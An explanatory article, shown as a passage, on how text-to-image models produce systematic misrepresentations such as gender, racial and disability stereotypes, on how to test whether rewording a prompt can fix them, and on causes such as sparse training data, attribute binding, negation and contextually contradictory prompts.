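# Correcting misrepresentations in text-to-image models that cannot be fixed by prompting

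## How does a word become a picture, and what counts as misrepresenting a subject?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users of the company's tools create 4 billion images a week. Text-to-image models repeatedly get some subjects wrong in the same way. A request for a pig farm produces a picture of pigs strolling on grass, and a request for a chief executive nearly always produces a picture of a man. Often the user can correct this with a more explicit prompt, such as "a female CEO". Sometimes the picture is wrong however the user words the prompt, and only a change to the system itself can correct it. Whether rewording works depends on how the system processes the words.

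### From "a photo of a CEO" to an image

Suppose a user types "a photo of a CEO". In a commercial product, another program may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. This step, called prompt revision, may add only a few descriptive phrases, or it may be more extensive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web searches to develop a basic prompt before the final image is generated.

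The steps after that are easiest to follow in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model, and *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) describes them. A network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embedding depends on context. "Roses" has a different embedding in "a pack of blue roses" than in "a pack of roses", because the encoder adds some information from "blue" to the embedding of the noun. In the same way, "CEO" has different embeddings in "a photo of a CEO" and "a photo of a female CEO".

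The picture starts as random noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same image, and a new seed gives a new one. A second network uses the noise and the embeddings to estimate a slightly cleaner version. The program moves the image a little way toward that estimate and repeats the process until no noise remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

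The words influence the picture through the cross-attention layers of this second network, 16 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each region of the half-finished image, a cross-attention layer computes a query, a vector that describes what is forming there. For each token of the prompt it computes two vectors. One is a key, which the layer compares with the queries to decide which regions the token affects. The other is a value, which holds what the token contributes to those regions. Two matrices produce them: the key projection $W_K$ turns an embedding $c$ into the key $W_K c$, and the value projection $W_V$ turns it into the value $W_V c$. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output of the layer is

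$$O=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every region against every token, and the division by $\sqrt{m}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns each region's scores into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose that in a region where a face is forming, "CEO" has a share of 0.8 and the other tokens have 0.2 between them. Four fifths of what that region takes from the text is then the value vector of "CEO". If that vector leans toward male faces, so will the region.

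The keys and values depend only on the text, so for a given prompt they are the same at every step and under every seed, while the queries change with the image. This helps explain how a thousand different pictures of a CEO can share a tendency.

The entries of $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. These two kinds of matrix hold only 2.2% of the weights in Stable Diffusion's image network. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the web. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, on examples or rewards chosen for a particular purpose. Rewording a prompt changes the embeddings but not the weights.

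Newer generators depart from this design to varying degrees. Stable Diffusion 3, released in June 2024, uses an architecture that integrates attention from text and images, according to the review *Advances in artificial intelligence*. The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image as a sequence, with each part conditioned on the parts before it. OpenAI would not disclose which approach Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The account above therefore fits open diffusion models closely but the leading commercial systems only roughly.

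### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a CEO" doesn't specify sex, age, skin color, clothes, background or lighting, but a photo of a person has to show most of these. The model fills them in based on regularities in its training data. Its default for an attribute is what it draws when the prompt leaves that attribute open.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) sorts such additions into attributes, objects and relations. A model may always draw "a wedding cake" as tall, tiered and white, add a rider to "a horse", or show the man in "a man and a dog" walking the dog on a leash. The paper calls all of these additions hallucination and separates them from failures to draw what the prompt asked for. That separation is useful, but the label is too broad for deciding what needs correcting, because it also covers useful defaults. Orgad and colleagues, for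 example, count blue skies and red roses among the assumptions that serve users well. Without such defaults, someone who wants a landscape would have to specify even the blue sky.

A default becomes a problem when it is much narrower than the subject. Using random seeds, Orgad and colleagues found women in only 4% of Stable Diffusion's images for "A photo of a CEO". Later systems do somewhat better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 79% of the individuals GPT-4o drew for open prompts such as "a doctor" were male, down from 86% for the company's earlier model, DALL·E 3. OpenAI also generated 20 images for each prompt. GPT-4o's images showed more than one gender for 46% of the prompts about individuals, and for the rest, all 20 showed the same gender.

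A model's default can be more skewed than its training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2024 measurement by Seshadri and colleagues in which about 10% of the people generated for "engineer" were women, compared with 25% in the training set.

### Wrong by what standard?

A misrepresentation here means a systematic tendency to depict a subject in a way that departs from a stated standard. A single picture of a male CEO is not a mistake, since many CEOs are men.

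The word "systematic" excludes one-off errors. Image generators are notoriously bad at hands and sometimes draw one with six fingers. Another seed may well give five, and the extra finger implies nothing about the person in the picture. But if a model drew violinists, and nobody else, with six fingers under almost every seed, it would be misrepresenting violinists.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the "stated standard". Smith and colleagues distinguish bias, which they treat as a measured skew, from fairness, which requires a target to measure against, and they criticize researchers for seldom defending the target they pick. The 79% figure for GPT-4o is a measurement, and whether it is too high depends on what the share should be. OpenAI states that its data do not imply any single correct balance.

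One possible standard is how things usually are. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025) applies it to farm animals. DALL·E 3 automatically revised the prompt "A pig farm." to describe free-roaming pigs outdoors 99% of the time, and often mentioned their curly tails. On modern farms in the global north, pigs rarely have intact curly tails because farmers remove them at birth. Dairy cows there rarely have access to pasture. The standard is fairly easy to state in this case, and the pictures clearly don't meet it.

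For groups of people, the usual standard is a population statistic, such as the share of women among doctors, but the result depends on which population is used. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, had DALL·E 2 draw 100 American doctors in each of 19 specialties. Compared with the existing physician workforce, the images significantly underrepresented women in six specialties and overrepresented them in seven. Compared with current residents, the doctors still in specialty training, the same images underrepresented women in twelve. Other researchers aim for equal shares instead of matching real-world figures. Any numerical target also needs a tolerance. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5% of US workforce statistics, a count that depends on the width of the band.

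A third standard is how the people depicted want to be shown, which researchers learn through interviews and focus groups. The title of one such study, on pictures of disabled people (Mack et al., 2024), quotes the complaint "they only care to show us the wheelchair", a problem that counting the people in the pictures would not reveal.

These standards can conflict, as when a generator shows the right proportion of women but portrays them wrongly. Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, examined images of British specialists from two free generators. One of them, Microsoft Designer, matched the real proportion of women among plastic surgeons. Yet the women in the study's images, especially the plastic surgeons and dermatologists, tended to have make-up, jewelry and accentuated features. Hartley and Fisher did not ask women surgeons what they thought of this, but they see a risk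 that such images make it seem acceptable to sexualize women at work.

Varying the demographics of the people in a picture can also make it historically inaccurate. OpenAI runs a separate test on prompts such as "The founding fathers", where demographic variety would be an error. It reports that GPT-4o gave the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL·E 3 92%. Companies that pushed for variety without such a check have had to account for the results publicly.

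### Twenty-four doctors

A test of ChatGPT illustrates these distinctions. In December 2025 Sati Heer-Stavert, a general practitioner and associate clinical professor at the University of Warwick, asked it for photorealistic headshots of doctors and published the results in a feature in *The BMJ*, a medical journal. According to BMJ Group, Heer-Stavert used one template and varied only the specialty and the label: "an NHS doctor" (the NHS is Britain's public health service), "a UK doctor" or "a US doctor". Heer-Stavert made each request in a new chat with saved memory off and kept the first image, which gave eight images per label, or 24 in total.

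Six of the 24 showed women. In 2024, women made up 40% of doctors on the UK's official register of qualified specialists, and the US share is approaching 40%. The images therefore fall short of a population standard, but chance could explain the shortfall. If each image independently had a 40% chance of showing a woman, about one in ten batches of 24 would contain six or fewer women. Taken alone, six out of 24 is compatible with an underlying share of roughly 12% to 45%.

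All six women were in obstetrics and gynecology or in pediatrics, specialties in which just over 60% of doctors are women. Each label had one image per specialty, so every picture in those two fields showed a woman and all 18 pictures in the other fields showed a man. Even if women made up only 30% of the doctors in those other fields, 18 men in a row would turn up by chance about once in 600 attempts. That figure is rough, because the true shares vary by specialty and a pattern noticed afterward looks more striking than one predicted in advance. The result still suggests that the model depicts a field's majority gender as if it were the only one in the field.

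The labels had a starker effect. All eight "NHS" doctors appeared to belong to an ethnic minority, and all eight "UK" doctors appeared white. On the register, 58% of doctors identify as white. If the label made no difference, such a complete split would occur about once in 6,400 tries. Eight pictures per label are enough to detect an effect this large, even though judging ethnicity from a face is subjective.

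The 24 images are too few to measure a moderate skew or support a firm conclusion about any one specialty, since each combination of label and specialty has a single picture. Sutera and colleagues mention an earlier study with 12 faces per specialty that found no significant difference from data on residents, and they attribute the disagreement with their own result partly to that study's smaller sample. For British doctors, Hartley and Fisher's 1,200 images across 30 specialties give a much steadier estimate. Men appeared in 82% of the images but made up 47% of the doctors whom the NHS in England had recently recruited into specialty training. Neither of their generators produced a single female general practitioner. Hartley and Fisher tested different and mostly older systems, however, so the 82% figure does not carry over to the ChatGPT of December 2025.

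Heer-Stavert's pictures came from the whole ChatGPT system, so the skew could have arisen in the image model or in the text that reached it. The prompts also never mentioned the doctor's sex, so we don't know whether asking for a woman would have produced one in the fields where only men appeared.

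## How can one tell that prompting cannot fix a misrepresentation?

A second batch of images would show whether prompting can fix the misrepresentation in Heer-Stavert's 24 doctors. It would use the same template, with "a female US doctor" in place of "a US doctor", for the six specialties where every picture showed a man. If nearly all the new pictures show women, the misrepresentation is a default one, meaning that it disappears when the prompt explicitly asks for the right depiction. If men still appear despite that request, the misrepresentation is prompt-resistant.

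The counts for open and explicit prompts need different standards. An open prompt such as "a surgeon" should give a mixture, though people can argue about the proportions. Pictures for "a female surgeon" should show a woman, so if only 40% do, the prompt fails more often than it works. A study that tests only open prompts can show a skew, but not whether users could correct it themselves.

### Does it, and can it?

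*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) combines two metrics in one benchmark. The Does-It Metric measures what a model draws when the prompt leaves an attribute open, and the Can-It Metric measures whether the model draws the attribute on request.

The benchmark starts from 30 kinds of everyday things, such as tables, birds and refrigerators. Each has open prompts like "A table in a living room", and each open prompt has explicit versions that add one attribute, such as "metal" or "glass". A language model wrote most of the 930 open prompts and 14,641 explicit ones. The researchers generated 30 images per explicit prompt and a matching number for the open prompts.

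A separate model that answers questions about pictures does the scoring. For a metal table the question is whether the figure shows "a metal dining table", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Let $\bar s(a)$ be the average of this score for attribute $a$ over all the images from a prompt $p$. The benchmark compares it with the scores of the competing attributes:

$$S(p,a)=\bar s(a)-\frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\bar s(a')$$

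Here $A$ is the set of attributes of one type, such as the materials a table can have. Suppose the open prompt gives average scores of 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.1 for metal (these numbers are invented). Wood gets $0.9-0.15=0.75$ and metal gets $0.1-0.55=-0.45$, so the model strongly favors wood by default. Now suppose "A metal table in a living room" gives 0.9 for metal, 0.2 for wood and 0.1 for glass. Metal now gets 0.75, so the model can draw metal tables but rarely does so unless asked. A negative score for metal under the second prompt would mean that other materials still dominated the pictures.

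The overall Does-It score is one minus the average absolute value of $S$ under open prompts, so a score of 1 means perfect balance. The overall Can-It score is the average of $S$ for the requested attributes. Teotia and colleagues tested LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L (apparently Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Large), FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, and the proprietary model Flow-Int.

| Model | Weights | Does-It | Can-It |
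|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The larger models tended to follow explicit prompts better and show less variety without them, although FLUX.1-dev, the largest, scored well below LDM3.5L on Can-It. Raising Flow-Int's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, from 2 to 7.5 lowered its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802. That drop is larger than the spread between the four models, so any comparison of an open prompt with an explicit one should keep the settings fixed. A Can-It score of 0.374 is a difference between averages and doesn't mean that 37.4% of the pictures were right. Does-It scores aren't success rates either.

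The scores of single pairs are more useful than these averages for diagnosing a particular misrepresentation. Open prompts about airplanes gave passenger planes and hardly ever military ones, but the models could draw military planes when the prompt named them, so passenger planes were a default. Beds "without pillows" were prompt-resistant, because all four models still drew the pillows. Flow-Int also failed at convertible cars, which the other three models managed, so resistance to prompting depends on both the model and the subject.

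In the benchmark, LDM3.5L also drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. Most of the models had similar trouble with "open" and "closed" objects. In such cases a user might do better by asking less explicitly, so it is worth making both counts even when the explicit prompt has already failed.

Teotia and colleagues excluded people because how varied pictures of people should be is partly a question of values. The evidence about people comes from smaller, messier experiments.

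### Black doctors and white children

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist at Oxford, tried to reverse the "white savior" image, in which a white doctor helps suffering Black children. Alenichev worked with the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens. According to Oxford's Ethox Centre, they used version 5.1 of the image generator Midjourney and published a comment in *The Lancet Global Health* that August.

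One of the researchers' prompts was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, lists others, including "Traditional African healer is helping poor and sick white children" and prompts for Black African doctors giving white children food, vaccines or medicine.

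The comment and the NPR story give slightly different results. Axbom (2024), in *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice*, quotes the comment's finding that in over 300 images the recipients of care were "always rendered Black". NPR puts the total at over 350 images and says the children were "almost always" Black, although a photo caption in the same story says "always". NPR also reports Alenichev's estimate that the doctors were white in 22 of the images.

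One image may explain the difference between "always" and "almost always". Of the 152 images for the healer prompts, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints, and one showed a Black healer holding the hands of a white child. According to NPR, no other image in the experiment showed a Black figure tending to a white child. "Always" could therefore be accurate if it refers only to the doctor prompts. That would not explain why the totals differ, but in both accounts the success rate was zero or close to it.

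As a control, the researchers also prompted for each figure separately, and Midjourney had no trouble producing Black African doctors or white suffering children. Even in the combined prompts, it got the doctor's race right more than nine times out of ten, if Alenichev's estimate is correct. Midjourney could therefore depict each figure alone but failed to combine them as prompted. Attention layers tend to blend the features of different people in a scene, which probably contributed to the failure. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) calls this semantic leakage.

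Some of the experiment's most striking pictures came from open prompts, so they don't show whether prompting can help. The prompt "HIV patient receiving care" doesn't mention race, and 148 of its 150 images showed Black patients. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) includes an image, generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", in which an elephant appears as the doctor supervising a group of children. Both results reveal fairly grotesque defaults, but neither prompt had asked for anything else.

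### What 300 failures prove

Alenichev told NPR that the experiment was not meant as a rigorous study. A long run of failures still supports a numerical conclusion. Suppose a prompt gives the right picture with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance that $n$ images in a row are all wrong is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

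If 300 images in a row fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Shorter runs are much weaker evidence, since the success rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 failures and 39% after six.

By the same arithmetic, someone whose prompt works 1% of the time would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of at least one good picture. If the prompt works 30% of the time, four images would give about a 75% chance. Many users would be content with that, even though the model still gets the subject wrong most of the time.

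The calculation depends on how the images divide among prompts. If the 300 images came from ten different wordings, with 30 images each, 30 failures would only put the success rate for any one wording below 9.5%. A wording that works 5% of the time would fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. The 1% limit would then apply to the average over the ten wordings. Since Alenichev and colleagues tried many phrasings, their total is better evidence against prompts of this general kind than against any particular prompt.

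The limit also does not apply to wordings that nobody tried. A failed search covers only a tiny sample of the endless ways to phrase a request, and the wordings in it usually resemble each other because the same people thought of them. The search also covers only one version of one model.

When a search for a working prompt fails, the model may also still be able to produce the image with guidance other than text. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua wanted pictures of stylish older Africans on a fashion runway. According to NPR, prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" gave him ragged, poor-looking people. Midjourney also accepts pictures as input, so Afegbua supplied about 40, including photos of his parents and of fashion shows, and got the runway scenes he had failed to get with text alone. Teotia and colleagues likewise caution that when a model has a low Can-It score, other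 kinds of guidance may succeed where an explicit prompt does not.

### Prompts that work but are hard to find

Axbom repeated the Midjourney experiment with a free web version of Stable Diffusion, and the results show how unpredictable the search for a working prompt can be. The "photojournalism" prompt failed six times out of six. The simpler "Black African doctor and white child" still produced a Black child. Adding "European" produced a white child beside a Black doctor, but the child wore a doctor's white coat and stethoscope. When Axbom then added "sick", the child was Black again.

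After Axbom published this, a reader using Adobe Firefly, another generator, suggested the prompt "black doctor treating blonde European child hospital", which had taken only one quick revision to find. "Blonde" also helped in Stable Diffusion, where Axbom got a Black doctor treating a white child. Adding "in Africa" produced a Black child with blonde hair.

So a working prompt existed for at least two generators, and it would have been wrong to conclude from Axbom's first attempts that Stable Diffusion could not draw the scene. But a prompt that works only by narrowing the subject is at best a partial fix. This one specified blonde children. Most white children aren't blonde, and Axbom left the problem of drawing dark-haired ones unsolved.

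Alenichev seems to have had a similar experience later. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) describes a February 2026 panel discussion at which Alenichev presented experiments with Midjourney. A complex prompt had finally produced Black African doctors helping white children, but as Alenichev kept iterating on the picture, the doctor turned white and the children turned Black. Sadki does not name the version of Midjourney. If it was 5.1, the success would show that the earlier failures prove little about wordings nobody had tried yet.

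For practical purposes, a misrepresentation is prompt-resistant if a plain and complete description of the scene fails to correct it, even if an expert can get around it. A charity worker who types "a Black doctor treating a white child" has already asked for the right picture. That person can't reasonably be expected to discover that "blonde" helps and "sick" hurts, or to notice when an update changes which words work. A fair test therefore uses several wordings that ordinary users would type, with enough images for each.

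The hidden prompt is still useful to whoever maintains the system, because it proves that the existing weights can produce the scene. A developer can insert the wording automatically or use its output as the target of a correction. Neither option is available if nobody can find such a prompt.

### The wheelchair problem

Most of the evidence about disability comes from open prompts, so it is less bleak than it first looks. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a person with a disability", and nearly 100% of the images contained a wheelchair. According to US figures in Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if every adult with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, only about 43% of disabled adults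 would use one.

However, the prompt didn't ask for anything other than a wheelchair, so the result measures a default. Experiments that name a particular disability come closer to testing prompting. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, made 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. They used a standard measure of how alike two images are to compare images of "a person with a disability" with images of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. In Stable Diffusion XL, the images from the general prompt had an average similarity of 0.90 to those for mobility impairment, 0.81 to those for blindness and 0.82 to those for deafness. The gaps in DALL·E 3 were smaller but in the same direction. Naming blindness or deafness evidently moved the pictures away from the default, but the measure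 also responds to things like lighting and background, so it doesn't show whether the pictures became accurate.

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, from July 2026, introduces a much larger benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH. Lichtenberg and colleagues ran 352 prompts through 17 models, 15 open and two closed, and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, for a total of 119,680. The prompts describe a person with no stated impairment or with one of seven labels, such as "disabled", "mobility impaired" or "blind", sometimes in a particular place or doing a particular activity. Software sorted the images into ten clusters by appearance, and "wheelchair" was among the most common words in the captions of two clusters.

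The makeup of those two clusters shows roughly how much the wheelchair depends on the label. If the prompts divide equally among the eight groups, about 73% of all the "disabled" images and 81% of the "mobility impaired" ones fell into the wheelchair clusters. For "impaired" the figure was about 15%, and for "blind", "deaf", "mute" and "deafblind" together it was under 3%. These are not exact counts of wheelchairs, since some images in those clusters may lack one and a few elsewhere may include one, but the differences between labels are very large. A user can apparently get an image of a disabled person without a wheelchair by naming blindness or deafness, so the wheelchair is largely a default misrepresentation.

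More specific prompts also have bad defaults. Lichtenberg and colleagues found blindfolds in many pictures of blind people, and the models sometimes drew deaf people much like people with no impairment. In the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, "a chronic illness" often produced images of people in hospital beds with their faces covered. These prompts name the disability but don't describe how the person looks, so the results don't show whether a better prompt would remove the blindfold.

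To find out, a tester would have to describe the alternative, for instance "a blind woman walking with a white cane". A positive description is better than "without a blindfold", because a failure of the negative wording might reflect only a general weakness with negation. The models in DIMCIM, for example, drew pillows on beds "without pillows". Some image generators get around this with a separate negative prompt that lists things to leave out, and Abdel Magid and colleagues show examples in which it changed the pictures of disabled people.

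### Do the famous failures persist?

In April 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge tried to make a picture of an East Asian man with a white woman using Meta's image generator. VentureBeat reported that Sato tried "dozens of times", with prompts such as "Asian man and white wife", and kept getting two Asian people. The one accurate image came from the reverse request, for an Asian woman with a white husband. Thorbecke of CNN got only Asian couples for either pairing, and a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples (*Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*). All these prompts stated the race of both people, so they test whether explicit prompting fixes the problem, although the number of images was small.

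The failure was less complete within about a week. NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* (2024) describes a new test on April 10, in which "Asian husband and white wife" and two similar prompts worked. "Asian man and Caucasian woman on wedding day" gave women of varying races, and the testers could not get a couple with a child. Meta had not commented, so it is unclear whether the company changed something or the later testers happened to choose wording that worked. The test is more than two years old and doesn't show how Meta's generator behaves today.

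*BiasIG*, a benchmark published in April 2026 that covers eight models, still reports failures on the same pairing, "one East Asian husband with one White wife", although the models could draw the reverse. Since they can put two people of different races in one picture, a general weakness with mixed couples cannot be the whole explanation. However, *BiasIG* uses only eight images per prompt, and a model that failed on all eight could still have a success rate of up to 31%, so the case depends on the pattern across models.

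A recent paper may test older models. INCLUDE-BENCH includes Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, and its two closed models, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, date from 2025. Its results therefore can't be carried over to OpenAI's Images 2.6, which may handle an explicit request quite differently. The evidence from 2026 shows only that some models still failed on these requests, so the newest commercial systems need their own test. Such a test needs few pictures. Sixty wrong pictures in a row for one plain wording would put its success rate below 5%, while 12 right ones out of the first 15 would show that the wording now usually works.

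## Why does a more explicit prompt sometimes fail?

A prompt's failure can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The training images may include too few examples of the subject, the text encoder may misrepresent the request, or a strong association with one word may override another. These problems are harder to overcome because the first few steps of generation settle the layout. Several of them can contribute to a single failure, and counting bad images doesn't show which ones are responsible.

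### Too few examples

If very few training images show something, naming it in the prompt barely affects the output. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that performance rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore improves performance about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. For image generators, however, the performance measure was an aesthetics score, and an attractive image of the wrong thing could also score well.

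In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a face or an art style. They generated 1,000 images for each of several hundred celebrities, politicians and styles, using three versions of Stable Diffusion, and compared each subject's likeness with the number of training pictures of it. Recognizable imitation began at 200 to 600 pictures, depending on the model and the type of subject.

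This threshold implies that adding a few hundred pictures of an obscure face to the training set would make the face recognizable. A direct test would train many copies of the model with different numbers of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 pictures, so they compared different people within one trained model instead. That comparison works only if no other factor that affects the result varies with the number of pictures. A film star's photos may well be sharper and more varied than a local politician's, which would distort the estimate. The threshold is for faces and styles, and a scene with several people could need far more examples.

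Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, looked for failures across a much wider range of subjects. Their program, FailureAtlas, has a vocabulary of 758 things and 437 attributes. It starts with prompts that name one thing, then adds one attribute, then a second. It generates 25 images for each prompt, and a model that can interpret pictures checks them. A prompt fails if its success rate is below 80%, a strict standard. The program doesn't extend a prompt that has already failed, so it finds the simplest version of each problem.

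In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 21% of the things failed when prompted alone. When the program added one attribute to the things that had passed, 84% of the new prompts failed. For example, the model could draw a zebra but often failed to draw a sitting one. Midjourney's trouble depicting Black doctors treating white children fits the same pattern of familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination.

Chen and colleagues then counted how often things and attributes appeared in a sample of one million items from the model's training data. The ones that failed were rarer on average. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't add the missing pictures and retrain the model. Some words, such as "badminton" and "sensor", failed although they were fairly common. The count mostly covers single words, so we can learn little from it about rare combinations.

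Teotia and colleagues compared one model's training pictures with its output for open prompts, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the balance of attributes in the two. Because the prompts were open, this result helps explain the model's defaults but not why an explicit prompt fails.

### Which word goes with which

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with pictures. CLIP can often do this using only the objects and colors a caption mentions, without recording which color belongs to which object, because the training data rarely include both a red car beside a green bench and a green car beside a red bench.

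CLIP's design adds to the problem. *Magnet* (2024) explains that CLIP computes each word's embedding from that word and the words to its left. In "a green bench and a red car", the embedding of "car" can therefore draw on both colors. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) measured this inside the encoder and found that the embedding of "car" drew heavily on "green" when the car was supposed to be red. T5, a text encoder from Google, made such mistakes less often. These measurements suggest why a model might give the car the wrong color, but they don't prove that this is the cause.

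*CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion with Sana, whose text encoder is the language model Gemma. Adding placement instructions to the prompt helped both models assign colors correctly, but the gain was about three times as large in Sana. Sana's better encoder is the likely reason, although the two models differ in other ways.

### How "without glasses" produces glasses

The evidence on negation is stronger because researchers have intervened in the encoder. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 images from the prompt "a man without glasses". The images scored 0.819 on a measure of how strongly an object detector finds glasses, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses".

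Li and colleagues then erased parts of the embeddings to see how the word "glasses" affects the picture. Stable Diffusion pads each prompt to 77 tokens by repeating a marker for the end of the text. The man still wore glasses when the researchers set the embedding of "glasses" to zero, and also when they set all the end markers to zero instead. The glasses disappeared only when the researchers erased both. Evidently, the end markers also contained the meaning of "glasses", which they had picked up from the prompt. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a few example images, and erasing so much often changed other parts of the picture.

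Both prompts contain "without glasses", so that phrase cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues note that many training photos of men show glasses that the captions don't mention. Even the prompt "a man" often produces them. So glasses are partly a default for men, and the encoder fails to turn "without" into an instruction that would cancel that default.

One likely reason is that captions seldom describe what is missing from a picture. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation in only 0.70% of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a dataset widely used to train public versions of CLIP. Even in those captions, the negation often had nothing to do with the picture. For example, the caption for a photo of ribs includes "You will NOT fail with this technique."

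Park and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on captions that correctly describe what is absent from an image. They put the new encoder into two image models without changing the image networks, and generated five images for each of 107 prompts with a negation. An image counted as a success if it showed the subject and left out the unwanted part. The success rate rose from 30% to 45% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 31% to 42% in Stable Diffusion XL. Since only the encoder changed, the original encoder must have caused some of the failures. But more than half of the images were still wrong, and Stable Diffusion XL became slightly worse at following prompts in general.

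Teaching an encoder about negation can also make results worse. CoN-CLIP, another encoder built for this purpose, reduced the success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 24%. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) suggests this happened because, given a prompt of the form "A without B", the model with CoN-CLIP omitted B more often but also omitted A more often.

### One word overrides another

A prompt can also fail when it contains no negation and the model can draw everything in it. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a conflict that involves a third concept the prompt doesn't mention. Concept A "contextually contradicts" concept B if the model strongly associates A with a concept C that is incompatible with B. For example, the prompt "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can be in a hive,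 but the model associates butterflies with flowers and draws a flower instead of the hive.

Given the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", the model draws a pen. Huberman and colleagues mapped each word's influence on the image and found that both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around the hand, but "writing" affected it much more. The words' shares of attention add up to one, so a large share for "writing" leaves less for "dart". The pen is consistent with this explanation, but the maps are only observations and don't show that changing the shares would correct the image.

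Their remedy gives better evidence. A language model, GPT-4o, looks for conflicts in the prompt and writes up to three substitute prompts for successive stages of generation. For a lion doing a handstand, the image model first gets "A man is doing a handstand in the park" for four steps. The prompt for the next two steps puts the man in a lion costume, and the prompt for the remaining 44 describes a lion. Because the model's weights don't change, if the lion then appears upside down, the model could already draw it, and a lack of training pictures cannot fully explain the earlier failure.

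GPT-4o also rated how well the images matched their prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100. On 100 difficult prompts, the method raised the average rating from 44 to 62 for FLUX.1-dev and from 56 to 64 for Stable Diffusion 3. These ratings are not enough on their own, because GPT-4o also wrote the substitute prompts. But 61 people also compared pairs of images, and they judged the new method's image more faithful than plain FLUX.1-dev's 81% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3's 70% of the time.

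The method still fails often, even with an average of 62. For example, it could not produce a white glove with six fingers or an upside-down bouquet in a vase. Huberman and colleagues attribute these failures to weaknesses in the underlying model, such as with exact numbers and orientations, which no sequence of text prompts will fix.

### The first few steps settle the layout

The staged prompts work because a diffusion model builds its image from coarse to fine. Early steps fix the background, pose and rough shapes, and later steps add texture and detail. If an association shapes the early steps, the rest of the prompt can change little more than the texture and detail.

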